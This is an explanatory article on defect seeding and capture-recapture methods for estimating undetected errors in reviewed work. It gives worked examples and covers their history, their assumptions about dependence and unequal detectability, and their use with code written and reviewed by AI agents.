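# Defect seeding and capture-recapture estimates of undetected errors

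## Two ways to estimate the errors nobody found

Defect seeding and capture-recapture are statistical methods that estimate how many errors remain in a piece of work after review. In defect seeding, an organization plants known errors in the work and counts how many the reviewers find. In capture-recapture, two or more reviewers search the same work separately, and the overlap between their lists is used to estimate how many errors are on neither list. Software engineers adopted both methods in the second half of the twentieth century, for programs and design documents that people wrote and other people checked. AI systems now write a large share of new code, and an organization that accepts their work faces the same question of how many errors get past its review.

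A review by itself gives a count of the errors found but not the *detection rate*, the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. Suppose a reviewer reads a program and reports 12 errors. That is 80 percent of the errors if the program contained 15, but only 20 percent if it contained 60, which would leave 48 undetected.

Some organizations compare the number of errors found in a review with their historical average. They order a second review if the count is unusually high, which suggests a poor document, or unusually low, which suggests a poor review. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, a study of estimation methods for software, points out that a good document also produces a low count and so gets a second review it does not need, while a bad document reviewed carelessly can produce an average count and pass. The comparison is reliable only where documents have roughly the same density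 of errors.

### Planting errors

Seeding measures the detection rate on a known number of errors. One person puts errors into the work and records where they are, and the reviewers then search as they normally would. Cameron (2013) specifies in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the reviewers do not know about the planting. Afterwards, the person with the record sorts the findings into *planted errors* and *real errors*, which arose in the work without being planted. All the planted errors then have to be removed, including those the reviewers missed.

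Let S be the number of planted errors, s the number of planted errors that the reviewers found, and n the number of real errors that they found. Their detection rate on planted errors is s/S. If they found real errors at the same rate, then n is the fraction s/S of all the real errors, and the estimated total is

N = nS/s

which is the form that Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives. Take a program with 50 planted errors, of which the reviewers find 40, along with 120 real errors. The detection rate is 80 percent. Since 120 is 80 percent of 150, the estimate is 150 real errors in total and 30 *missed errors*, real errors still in the work after review. Had the reviewers found only 20 of the 50 planted errors, the same 120 real errors would imply a total of 300, with 180 missed.

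Pfleeger describes a version of seeding for judging whether any errors remain at all. Testers work until they have found all S planted errors. If they have found no real errors by then, the confidence that the program contains none is S/(S + 1). Ten planted errors give 10/11, or 91 percent, and meeting a contract requirement of 98 percent takes 49 planted errors.

The fraction comes from the order of discovery. If the program contained one real error, as easy to find as the planted ones, that error would be equally likely to appear at any place in a sequence of S + 1 discoveries. The test would miss it only if it came last, which has probability 1/(S + 1). The 91 percent is therefore the chance that the test would have exposed a single real error. Pfleeger interprets it as the probability that the program has no errors, but that probability also depends on how likely the program was to contain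 errors before testing.

### Comparing two reviewers

Seeding needs planted errors that resemble the real ones, but Pfleeger points out that nobody knows what the real ones are like before finding them. Records from earlier projects help if the organization has built something similar. To avoid the problem, Pfleeger suggests having two groups test the same program independently and comparing their results.

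Suppose the first reviewer finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors appear on both lists. The *overlap estimate* of the total number of errors is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

With 20 errors on the first list, 15 on the second and 10 on both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The reviewers found 25 different errors between them (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves an estimated 5 that both missed.

The formula works because each reviewer's list can be used to test the other reviewer. The second reviewer's 15 errors are known to be in the program, and the first reviewer, searching separately, found 10 of them. So m/n₂, here 10/15 or two thirds, estimates the first reviewer's detection rate, just as the share of planted errors found does in seeding. If the 20 errors the first reviewer found are two thirds of all the errors, the total is 30. Swapping the reviewers gives the same total, because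 the second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20 errors, a rate of one half, and 15 is half of 30.

Sorting the errors by who found them shows where the missing number comes from.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 10 | 10 |
| First reviewer missed it | 5 | unknown |

In the left-hand column, the first reviewer found two errors for every one missed. If the same ratio holds in the right-hand column, where the first reviewer found 10 errors, that reviewer missed 5 there, which is the estimate for the empty cell. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give a separate formula for the number missed by both, (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/m, which here is 10 × 5 / 10 = 5.

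Webster and Kemp derive the overlap estimate from probabilities. If the two reviewers find any given error with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and search independently, both find it with probability p₁ × p₂. Replacing the three probabilities with the observed shares n₁/N, n₂/N and m/N gives m/N = (n₁/N) × (n₂/N), which can be solved for N. Webster and Kemp also illustrate the estimate with an urn holding an unknown number of white balls. One person draws some at random, paints them yellow and puts them back. A second person then draws again and counts the yellow ones. If yellow balls are common in the second draw, the first person must have painted a large share of the balls.

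The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the overlap. If the same two reviewers, who found 20 and 15 errors, had only 5 in common, the estimate would be 60 errors in total, of which they had found 30. With 14 in common, it would be about 21.4, of which they had found 21.

### The same calculation

Seeding is a special case of the overlap estimate, in which the person who plants the errors takes the place of the first reviewer. The planted errors are the painted balls. Consider all the errors in the seeded program, planted and real together. The "first list" is the record of the S planted errors. The review supplies the second list, with s + n errors on it, and the two lists have s errors in common. The overlap estimate for the whole is

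S × (s + n) / s = S + nS/s

Subtracting the S planted errors leaves nS/s, which is the seeding formula. In the earlier example, the lists have 50 and 160 errors, with 40 in common, so the estimate is 200 errors in the seeded program. Subtracting the 50 planted errors leaves 150 real ones, as before.

In practice, the two methods differ in how an organization gets the first list of errors. Seeding needs only one review, but somebody has to invent the errors. Capture-recapture uses errors that were already in the work, but it requires a second, separate search.

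### From populations to programs

*Introduction to the handbook* (Manly, McDonald and Amstrup, 2005) describes how Pierre Simon Laplace used the same calculation in 1802 to estimate the population of France. Laplace put the year's births in France at about one million. In a sample of communities with census figures, there were 71,866 births a year among 2,037,615 inhabitants, or about 3.5 percent of the population. At that rate, one million births meant a population of about 28.3 million. The newborns were the marked group, and the sampled communities were the second capture.

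Ecologists developed the method to estimate populations of animals that they could catch but not count in full. According to Webster and Kemp, Petersen devised it in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl. The formula n₁ × n₂ / m is usually called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate after them.

Planting errors in programs has a separate origin. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, from the early 1970s, Gerald Weinberg proposed "bebugging", which meant secretly adding errors to a program, mainly to train and motivate the programmer who had to find them. His model was a practice from radar surveillance. Radar operators lose alertness when they watch a screen for hours for a rare event, so surveillance systems showed them artificial aircraft. The share an operator noticed also measured their performance. In a 1972 technical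 report for IBM's Federal Systems Division, which Pfleeger summarizes, Harlan Mills turned planting errors into a way to estimate how many errors remained.

Capture-recapture reached software twenty years later, when Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, applied the ecologists' models to software inspections. Each reviewer corresponds to a trapping occasion and each error to an animal, which is marked when a reviewer writes it down. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains that an organization can use an estimate of the remaining errors to decide whether to inspect a document again. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research that followed in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. They found that most of the software studies evaluated the competing models, and that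 the field still needed experience from actual use.

### Inspections, code reviews and pull requests

A software inspection is a formal meeting at which a small team goes through a design or a program to find its errors. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the procedure used at IBM. Four people make a good team: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, the designer, the programmer who writes the code, and a tester. They study the material alone before they meet. In the meeting, one of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the work piece by piece while the others raise questions. The moderator notes each error with its type and severity, but the team doesn't try to work out solutions. Fagan defines an error as anything that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from meeting its specification. The team works slowly,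 covering about 150 lines of code an hour in sessions of no more than two hours. The work's author corrects the errors afterwards, and the moderator checks the corrections.

Fagan's teams found most of their errors in the meeting and far fewer during individual reading. A meeting produces one joint list, which has no overlap to measure, so an organization that wants a capture-recapture estimate has to collect each inspector's own list before the meeting.

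Fagan also reported a detection rate without using either method. In a program at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 of every 46 errors known after six months of use, or 82 percent. This measure is simple, but it takes half a year and counts only errors that somebody noticed. The true rate is lower if others remained in the program.

Most programmers today use a lighter procedure, code review, in which one or more colleagues read a change before it becomes part of the program. On GitHub, a widely used platform for storing and sharing code, this happens in a *pull request*. A developer makes the change on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main version untouched, and then proposes to merge it. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers see which lines have changed and comment on them individually, automated tests run, and the author revises. Once the required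 reviews and checks are complete, someone merges the change.

An AI coding agent may now write a pull request. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes agents as systems that break a high-level objective into subtasks, carry these out and adjust to the results with minimal human intervention. GitHub's own agent is a typical example. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a user assigns it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it works in the background in a temporary environment where it can change the code and run tests. It can then open a pull request, which GitHub tells the user to review thoroughly before merging.

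Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected 9,428 pull requests that five such agents had opened in 489 popular open-source projects by November 2025. The projects had merged 7,293 of them, about 77 percent. A merge means that somebody accepted the change, but the merge rate does not measure how many errors the accepted changes contained.

More than 40 percent of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, some 110 million, began with an agent's draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani argues that code review used to keep pace only because experienced programmers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, and that agents now write code far faster than anyone reads it.

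Many organizations have responded by having AI agents review code as well. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact share deserves some caution. Still, the "two reviewers" in the overlap estimate may well be two AI systems, or one system that reads the same change twice.

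### What both methods assume

Both calculations assume that nobody corrects an error or introduces a new one between the first search and the second, or between the planting and the review. In a pull request, this means all reviewers read the same version of the change, before the author starts to revise it.

Reviewers sometimes report a *false finding*, something that is not an error, and somebody must also remove these before counting. The next step is *matching*, which means deciding whether two reports describe the same error. One reviewer may write that a program crashes on an empty file, and another that a particular line lacks a length check, and these may or may not be the same error. In seeding, somebody must also decide whether a report refers to a planted error. These decisions affect the estimates because they determine m and s, the numbers by which the formulas divide. In the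 example with 20 and 15 errors, one fewer match raises the estimate from 30 to about 33.

Both methods also make an assumption about how hard errors are to find. Seeding assumes that reviewers find planted errors as readily as real ones, since it applies the detection rate for planted errors to the rest. The overlap estimate assumes that every error is equally easy to find, which Webster and Kemp identify as the key assumption behind all their estimates. When some errors are easier than others for every reviewer to find, statisticians call this heterogeneity; a plainer name is *unequal detectability*. It matters because the overlap estimate treats the errors on the second reviewer's list as representative of all the errors in the work. If that list contains mostly easy errors, the first reviewer's detection rate will look higher than it is.

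Finally, the overlap estimate assumes that the reviewers search independently. Under *dependence*, a reviewer is more or less likely to find an error if the other reviewer found it. The obvious precaution is to keep the reviewers from seeing each other's findings. An ordinary pull request shows all the comments on one page, so a second reviewer can read the first reviewer's comments before starting.

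## What the mathematics assumes and how it fails

Both methods estimate the number of missed errors from a few counts, and the estimates would vary by chance even if every assumption held. This uncertainty is fairly easy to calculate. Broken assumptions are a bigger problem because they can make an estimate far too high or too low with no sign of this in the counts.

### The uncertainty of a seeding estimate

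Reviewers who find 40 of 50 planted errors might have found 36 or 43 of another 50 equally hard ones. The 80 percent detection rate is therefore an estimate, and so is any figure calculated from it.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, treats the review as a draw from an urn. The program contains S planted errors and N real ones, and the reviewers find s + n of them altogether. If every error is equally likely to be among those found, the probability that exactly s of them are planted is

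C(S, s) × C(N, n) / C(S + N, s + n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution. After the review, everything in the formula is known except N, so one can try different values of N and see how probable each makes the actual result. In the example from the previous section, the reviewers found 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones. That result has a probability of about 16 percent if the program contained 150 real errors, and of less than 1 percent if it contained 200. The probability is highest at 150 (with 149 level), the same total that the seeding formula gives.

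A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 40 of 50 planted errors found, the standard Wilson interval for the detection rate runs from 67 to 89 percent. Dividing the 120 real errors found by these two rates gives totals of about 179 and 135, so the estimate of 30 missed errors has a plausible range of about 15 to 59. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of planted errors, always with 80 percent found.

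| Planted errors | Found | 95% interval for the detection rate | Missed real errors (estimate: 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 7 to 125 |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | 15 to 59 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 21 to 42 |

The ranges extend further above 30 than below it because the detection rate is in the denominator. They are also slightly too narrow because they leave out chance variation in the number of real errors found. A procedure in the 1977 report allows for this variation and gives a range of about 12 to 63 missed errors with 50 planted errors.

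Planting more errors narrows the interval but does not correct the bias that arises when planted errors are easier or harder to find than real ones. If reviewers find planted errors at the rate q and real errors at the rate r, the estimated total tends to N × r/q, where N is the true number of real errors. Suppose they find 80 percent of the planted errors but only half of the real ones, and the real errors they find number 120. The estimated total is 150, which implies that they missed 30. They actually missed 120 out of 240, four times the estimate, and could not detect this from the counts.

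### Sorting errors by difficulty

The 1977 report also considers programs in which some errors are harder to find than others. It assumes that anyone who sees an error can assign it to a category of difficulty, and that errors within a category are equally hard to find. In its example, two people separately search a program with 2,000 errors, of which 1,200 are easy to find, 600 medium and 200 hard.

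| | In the program | First person | Second person | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 400 | 480 | 160 |
| Medium | 600 | 60 | 100 | 10 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 500 | 580 | 170 |

Ignoring the categories gives an overlap estimate of 500 × 580 / 170, or about 1,706, which is almost 300 too low. The report's "Model 2" estimates each category separately. This gives the correct 1,200 easy and 600 medium errors, but no estimate for the hard ones, because the two lists have none in common. "Model 3" also assumes that the share of errors in each category is known. If 60 percent are easy, 1,200 easy errors imply 2,000 in total. The counts in this example are expected values. In a second version with slightly different overlaps, the easy errors imply a total of 2,133 and the medium ones 1,667.

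Known shares are even more useful in seeding. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 errors are planted in the same proportions as the real ones, 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard. A reviewer who finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and no hard ones should have found about 24, 5 and 0 of the planted errors, 29 in all. The simple formula then gives 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000, without sorting the findings by difficulty. This total includes the hard errors, although the reviewer found none, because missing the ten planted hard errors lowers the measured detection rate.

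Seeding can therefore cope with unequal detectability, provided that the planted errors have the same mix of difficulties as the real ones. To match that mix, an organization would have to know how many hard-to-find errors its work contains, including the kinds that its reviewers rarely find. The overlap estimate cannot be corrected this way, because it uses whatever errors the other reviewer happened to find in place of planted ones.

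### Small overlaps

The precision of an overlap estimate depends mostly on m, the number of errors on both lists, which is often small. The 1977 report gives the example of a program with 100 errors in which two people find 25 each. If their lists share 6 errors, the estimate is 104, and if they share 7, it is 89, with no possible value in between. If they share only 4, the estimate is 156, and the 90 percent interval runs from 88 to 328. The report also calculates that a reasonable estimate for a program with about 150 errors, with a standard deviation of 30, requires each person to find about 45 errors, of which about 13 will be on both lists.

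Dividing by a small number also makes the estimate too high on average. An overlap that happens to be low raises the estimate by more than an equally unusual high overlap lowers it. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

According to the 1977 report, if two people each find 60 of 270 errors, the uncorrected estimate averages 284 and Chapman's averages 270. The typical error of the estimate also falls, from about 68 to 60. Chapman's formula also gives a finite answer when the lists have nothing in common. For the reviewers in the previous section, who found 20 and 15 errors with 10 in common, it gives 29.5 instead of 30.

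Webster and Kemp quote the usual formula for the variance of this estimate:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

The variance here is 11.6, so the standard deviation is 3.4. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard deviations gives a 95 percent interval of about 23 to 36. But the reviewers have already found 25 different errors, so values below 25 are impossible. A log-normal interval avoids this problem by multiplying and dividing the estimated number of missed errors by the same factor. Here the estimate is 4.5 and the factor is about 3.7, so the interval runs from 1 to 17 missed errors, or 26 to 42 in total. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, tested intervals of this kind on data from two inspection experiments.

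Webster and Kemp argue that Chapman's estimate is often too small. They use the two lists to calculate the probability of each possible number of missed errors, then take the probability-weighted average. If all totals were equally likely beforehand and the lengths of the lists were fixed in advance, that average is (n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1)/(m − 2). For the two reviewers this gives 8.25 missed errors, against Chapman's 4.5. The average is higher because it includes large totals that are unlikely but possible. The gap between the two estimates shrinks as the overlap grows, so the choice of formula still matters with 10 errors in common but would hardly matter with several hundred.

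### How dependence distorts the overlap estimate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of all the errors that the two reviewers find. If finding an error made no difference to the other reviewer's chance of finding it, both would find a share p₁p₂. The covariance, written cov below, is by definition the difference between the share that they actually both find and this product. With many errors, n₁ is close to N × p₁, n₂ to N × p₂ and m to N × (p₁p₂ + cov). Putting these into n₁ × n₂ / m shows that the overlap estimate tends to

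N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + cov)

A positive covariance makes the estimate too low, and a negative one makes it too high. The effect is larger when reviewers find fewer errors. A covariance of 0.04 halves the estimate if both reviewers find 20 percent of the errors, but lowers it by only 6 percent if both find 80 percent.

Covariance can arise because one reviewer influences the other, for instance through comments on a shared page. It also arises between reviewers who never communicate, if some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 errors, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Two reviewers work independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of finding any given easy error and a 10 percent chance of finding any given hard one. The average results are as follows.

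| | Errors | Both find | One finds | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 0.5 | 9 | 40.5 |
| All | 100 | 41 | 18 | 41 |

Each reviewer finds 50 errors, 45 easy and 5 hard, and together they find 59. The overlap estimate is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. This estimate implies 2 missed errors when there are 41. It is too low because the second reviewer's list consists mostly of easy errors, so the first reviewer finds 82 percent of the errors on that list but only 50 percent of the errors in the program. With p₁p₂ equal to 0.25 and a covariance of 0.16, the formula above also gives 100 × 0.25 / 0.41, or about 61.

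Confidence intervals do not account for this bias. The log-normal interval for these counts has an upper limit of about 67 errors because it measures only how much the estimate would vary by chance if the assumptions were true. Statisticians had long expected a bias in this direction from experience and simulations, and Hwang and Huggins (2005) derived it mathematically for a broad class of estimators that ignore unequal detectability.

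When reviewers have different strengths, the opposite happens and the estimate is too high. Suppose the first reviewer finds 90 percent of 50 security errors and 10 percent of 50 errors in calculations, while the second does the reverse. Each again finds 50 errors, but only 9 are on both lists, so the overlap estimate is 278. There are only 100 errors, and the reviewers have found 91 of them. The 1977 report describes such reviewers as "fishing in different waters". An organization that chooses reviewers with different expertise improves its review but makes the overlap estimate less accurate, at least if it pools all the errors in one calculation.

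When reviewers have the same blind spots, as two runs of one AI model may, their lists of errors overlap heavily, which makes the review look thorough. If two lists are identical, the estimated number of missed errors is zero, however many the reviewers missed.

### Models that allow for differences

Statisticians have developed models that drop some of the assumptions behind the simple formula. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) lists four that suit software inspections. In the model names, t comes from ecology, where each trapping occasion is a separate time, and h stands for heterogeneity, or unequal detectability.

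| Model | Do reviewers differ? | Do errors differ? | Chance that reviewer i finds error j |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No | p |
| Mt | Yes | No | pᵢ |
| Mh | No | Yes | pⱼ |
| Mth | Yes | Yes | pᵢ × pⱼ |

The simple overlap estimate is based on model Mt, which allows one reviewer to be better than the other but assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Under M0, the estimate for two reviewers is (n₁ + n₂)²/(4m), which gives 30.6 for the reviewers who found 20 and 15 errors. All four models assume that reviewers work independently on any given error. Mth also assumes that an error that is hard for one reviewer is hard for the others, so it does not describe the two specialists above.

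Briand and colleagues recommend model Mh for inspections and two estimators for it, the jackknife and Chao's estimator. Both are usually used with more than two reviewers. Let t be the number of reviewers, D the number of different errors they found, f₁ the number that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ the number that exactly two found.

The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton introduced for this purpose in 1978, asks how much the total would fall with one reviewer fewer. Leaving out a reviewer removes the errors that only that reviewer found. Averaged over all t reviewers, the loss is f₁/t. The method then assumes that the number of missed errors is proportional to 1/t, so that it would shrink to zero as more reviewers joined. Under this assumption, going from t − 1 reviewers to t reveals just enough about the rate of shrinking to give the total:

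N = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁

If four reviewers find 25 errors, 12 of which only one of them found, the formula estimates a total of 25 + 0.75 × 12 = 34 errors. Versions that also use f₂, the number of errors found by exactly two reviewers, and the higher counts correct further for the assumption.

Chao's estimator makes no assumption about how the difficulties are distributed. The price is that it is a lower bound. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, set out the derivation. Under model Mh, an error with detection probability p has a probability (1 − p)ᵗ of escaping all t reviewers. Exactly one finds it with probability t × p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹, and exactly two find it with probability (t(t − 1)/2) × p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻². Adding these up over all the errors gives the expected number of missed errors and the expected values of f₁ and f₂. A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz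 inequality, connects the three sums:

[sum of (1 − p)ᵗ] × [sum of p²(1 − p)ᵗ⁻²] ≥ [sum of p(1 − p)ᵗ⁻¹]²

Solving for the first sum, and using the observed f₁ and f₂ in place of their expected values, gives at least ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂) missed errors. The estimated total is therefore

N = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂)

If no error was found by exactly two reviewers, f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 replaces f₁²/(2f₂). In the example of four reviewers with D = 25 and f₁ = 12, if f₂ = 4, Chao's estimate is 25 + 0.75 × 144/8 = 38.5.

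The two sides of the inequality are equal if all errors have the same detection probability, and otherwise the true number is higher. But the bound applies to expected values, so a particular set of counts can produce an estimate above the true total by chance. The bound also assumes that reviewers detect any given error independently of one another.

With only two reviewers, Chao's estimate equals the M0 estimate, so it cannot show whether some errors are harder to find than others. More reviewers make a considerable difference. The next table shows both estimates for the program with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, using expected counts.

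| Reviewers | Errors found | Jackknife | Chao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 68 | 61 |
| 3 | 64 | 73 | 68 |
| 4 | 67 | 78 | 84 |
| 5 | 70 | 84 | 97 |

With five reviewers, Chao's estimate is close to the true 100. Almost every easy error is on three or more lists, so the errors on only one or two lists are almost all hard ones, and their counts give a good estimate of how many hard errors remain. This works only because reviewers sometimes find hard errors. If each reviewer's chance of finding a hard error were 1 percent instead of 10, five reviewers would find about 52 errors and Chao's estimate would be 58, which is 42 too low.

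### The same counts, different totals

Two reviewers produce three counts: the errors both found, those only the first found, and those only the second found. The simple model also has three unknowns, the total number of errors and the two detection rates. It therefore fits any three counts exactly, as long as the lists share at least one error, so the counts cannot be used to test whether the reviewers were independent.

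The reviewers who found 20 and 15 errors illustrate this. Among the errors that the second reviewer found, the first reviewer's odds of finding an error were 2 to 1. The estimate of 30 assumes the same odds among the errors that the second reviewer missed. But the odds may have been different there, which would change the number of errors that both reviewers missed.

| Odds among errors the second reviewer missed | Missed by both | Total |
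|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| 2 to 1 (independence) | 5 | 30 |
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 35 |
| 1 to 2 | 20 | 45 |

All four rows fit the lists equally well, and none is an extreme case. The ratio between the two odds is 4 in the last row, compared with about 21 in the program with 50 easy and 50 hard errors.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every model needs an assumption about how the errors that somebody found relate to those that nobody found, and that this assumption cannot be tested with the lists. They call it the identifying assumption. They recommend stating it openly and checking how much the result changes under alternatives, as in the table. They argue against publishing an estimate when no assumption can be justified.

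Adding a third reviewer makes it possible to estimate the dependence between each pair of reviewers, because three lists divide the errors found into seven groups. Estimating the missed errors still requires an assumption, usually that the dependence between any two reviewers is the same among the errors the third found and those the third missed. For the program with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, this gives exactly the right answer, 36.5 missed errors, but only because the two groups in the example happen to be symmetric. If reviewers find hard errors 1 percent of the time, the same calculation gives less than one missed error, when the true number is about 49.

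An organization can estimate how dependent two reviewers are by planting errors in work they both search, because it then knows how many of the planted errors both missed. It can use that estimate for the real errors too, but doing so again assumes that planted and real errors resemble each other.

When some errors are harder to find than others, adding reviewers does not remove the difficulty. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, concluded that in this case the total is not *identifiable* without further conditions, meaning that different totals can produce the same distribution of observable data. Huggins gave a necessary condition for a solution but left open what would be sufficient. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, found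 that even with very large samples, an analyst could not choose between reasonable models that imply very different totals.

*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) contains numerical examples about animals and trapping occasions, but the mathematics is the same for errors and reviewers. In these terms, one example has five reviewers and two models of how the detection probability varies from error to error. One model uses a beta distribution and the other a logit-normal distribution, both common choices. The table shows what each model predicts for every 100 errors that at least one reviewer finds.

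| Model | Found by 1 | By 2 | By 3 | By 4 | By 5 | By nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

The two models' observable counts differ by at most a tenth of an error in 100, so only an enormous sample could distinguish them. Yet one model implies 83 missed errors and the other 156. Chao's formula gives 25 for either set of counts, a correct lower bound but far below both figures.

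The number of undetected errors can remain ambiguous even if none is practically impossible to find. Huggins had considered requiring every animal to have some minimum chance of being caught during the study, but Link shows that this is not enough. In another example, with six trapping occasions, every animal has at least a 5 percent chance of being caught at some point, yet two different distributions of capture probability produce exactly the same observable data. For every 100 animals caught, one implies 22 uncaught and the other 15.

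Other statisticians have contested how general the problem is. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, responded to Link with a criterion for when such models are identifiable. Link accepts that the total is identifiable if the probabilities are known to follow, for example, a beta distribution. The disagreement matters less in practice because a reviewing organization cannot know which family of distributions is right. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that the total is identifiable if one uses the full likelihood, which includes the probability of the number of animals caught. But they also found that the resulting estimates of the undetected share converge to a lower bound, which may be below the true value.

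Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, suggest estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of being recorded exceeds some threshold. In their simulations, this gave smaller errors than estimating the full total, even when the full total was the quantity of interest. A software organization could similarly estimate how many of the remaining errors its reviewers would have, say, at least a 10 percent chance of finding. This would help it decide whether another review of the same kind is worthwhile. The estimate leaves out errors that such reviews hardly ever find, some of which may matter a great deal once the program is running.

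### False findings and failed matches

Unequal detectability usually makes the overlap estimate too low, but false findings raise it. Suppose the two reviewers who found 20 and 15 real errors also each report 5 problems that are not errors, and nobody removes them. The lists now have 25 and 20 entries, but the overlap is still 10 because the reviewers' false findings are different. The estimate rises from 30 to 25 × 20 / 10 = 50.

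The size of the effect depends on each reviewer's precision, the share of reported errors that are real. Here the precisions are 20/25 = 0.8 and 15/20 = 0.75. If the reviewers share no false findings, the estimate equals the correct one divided by the product of the two precisions, which is 30 / (0.8 × 0.75) = 50. If they make the same mistakes, the overlap grows too. With all five false findings on both lists, the estimate is 25 × 20 / 15, or about 33, which looks reasonable but includes five errors that don't exist.

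False findings affect seeding more simply, by adding to n, the number of real errors that the reviewers appear to have found. If 30 of the 120 supposed real errors are false and the detection rate is 80 percent, the correct estimate is 112.5 real errors with 22.5 missed, instead of 150 with 30 missed.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect where the true total was known. The study examined a very long proof, written largely by an AI system for the proof checker Lean, and counted uses of one part of the proof by another, not errors. For a random sample of 1,000 files, the compiled proof recorded 74,660 uses of something defined in another file. A simple text search of the same files reported 14,704 uses, of which 12,025 were correct, a precision of 82 percent.

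Treating the compiled record and the text search as two reviewers gives an overlap estimate of 74,660 × 14,704 / 12,025, or about 91,300, which is 1.22 times the true number. The large overlap makes the 95 percent interval narrow, from 90,654 to 91,930, and the true total lies far below it. A more careful text search, with a precision of 87 percent, gave an estimate 1.14 times the true number.

However, these results are limited evidence about the overlap method, as Takamatsu and colleagues explain, because one of their two lists was the complete truth. Algebraically, the estimate divided by the true total is then always 1 divided by the precision of the other list, however much that list misses. Two real reviewers both have incomplete lists, so dependence and unequal detectability also affect the estimate. The study did find strongly unequal detectability. The simple text search found 97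 percent of the uses within a single file but only 16 percent of those across files. A proper test would compare two text searches with each other and judge the result against the compiled record, but the study leaves this for later work.

Mistakes in matching can bias an estimate in either direction. If somebody recognizes only 6 of the 10 errors that both reviewers found, the estimate rises from 30 to 50, as it would if each reviewer reported five false findings. If somebody treats different errors as the same, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Ecologists encounter both problems when they identify animals by their DNA. A laboratory error can make an animal that was already sampled look new. Lukacs and Burnham (2005) cite a study of wolves in which the rate of such errors could have made the estimate 5.5 times too high. They also cite work showing that estimates are too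 low when several animals have the same genetic profile.

In seeding, a matching error changes two counts at once. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 120 real ones, but describe 2 of the planted ones so vaguely that the person with the record of planted errors takes them for real ones. The counts become 38 and 122, and the estimate of missed real errors rises from 30 to about 39.

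Where matching is impossible, there is a way to manage without it if the reviewers have checked many separate items. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, use only the number of errors that each of two inspectors finds in each item. One inspector's counts cannot show whether items have many errors and the inspector misses most of them, or few errors and the inspector finds nearly all. With two independent inspectors, the counts rise and fall together from item to item, because both depend on how many errors each item contains. If the number of errors per item follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently, the average number per item is

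(first inspector's average × second inspector's average) / covariance of their counts

In simulations where items averaged 10 errors and inspectors found 40 and 70 percent of them, this gave an average estimate of 10.5 from 100 items, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 500 items, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

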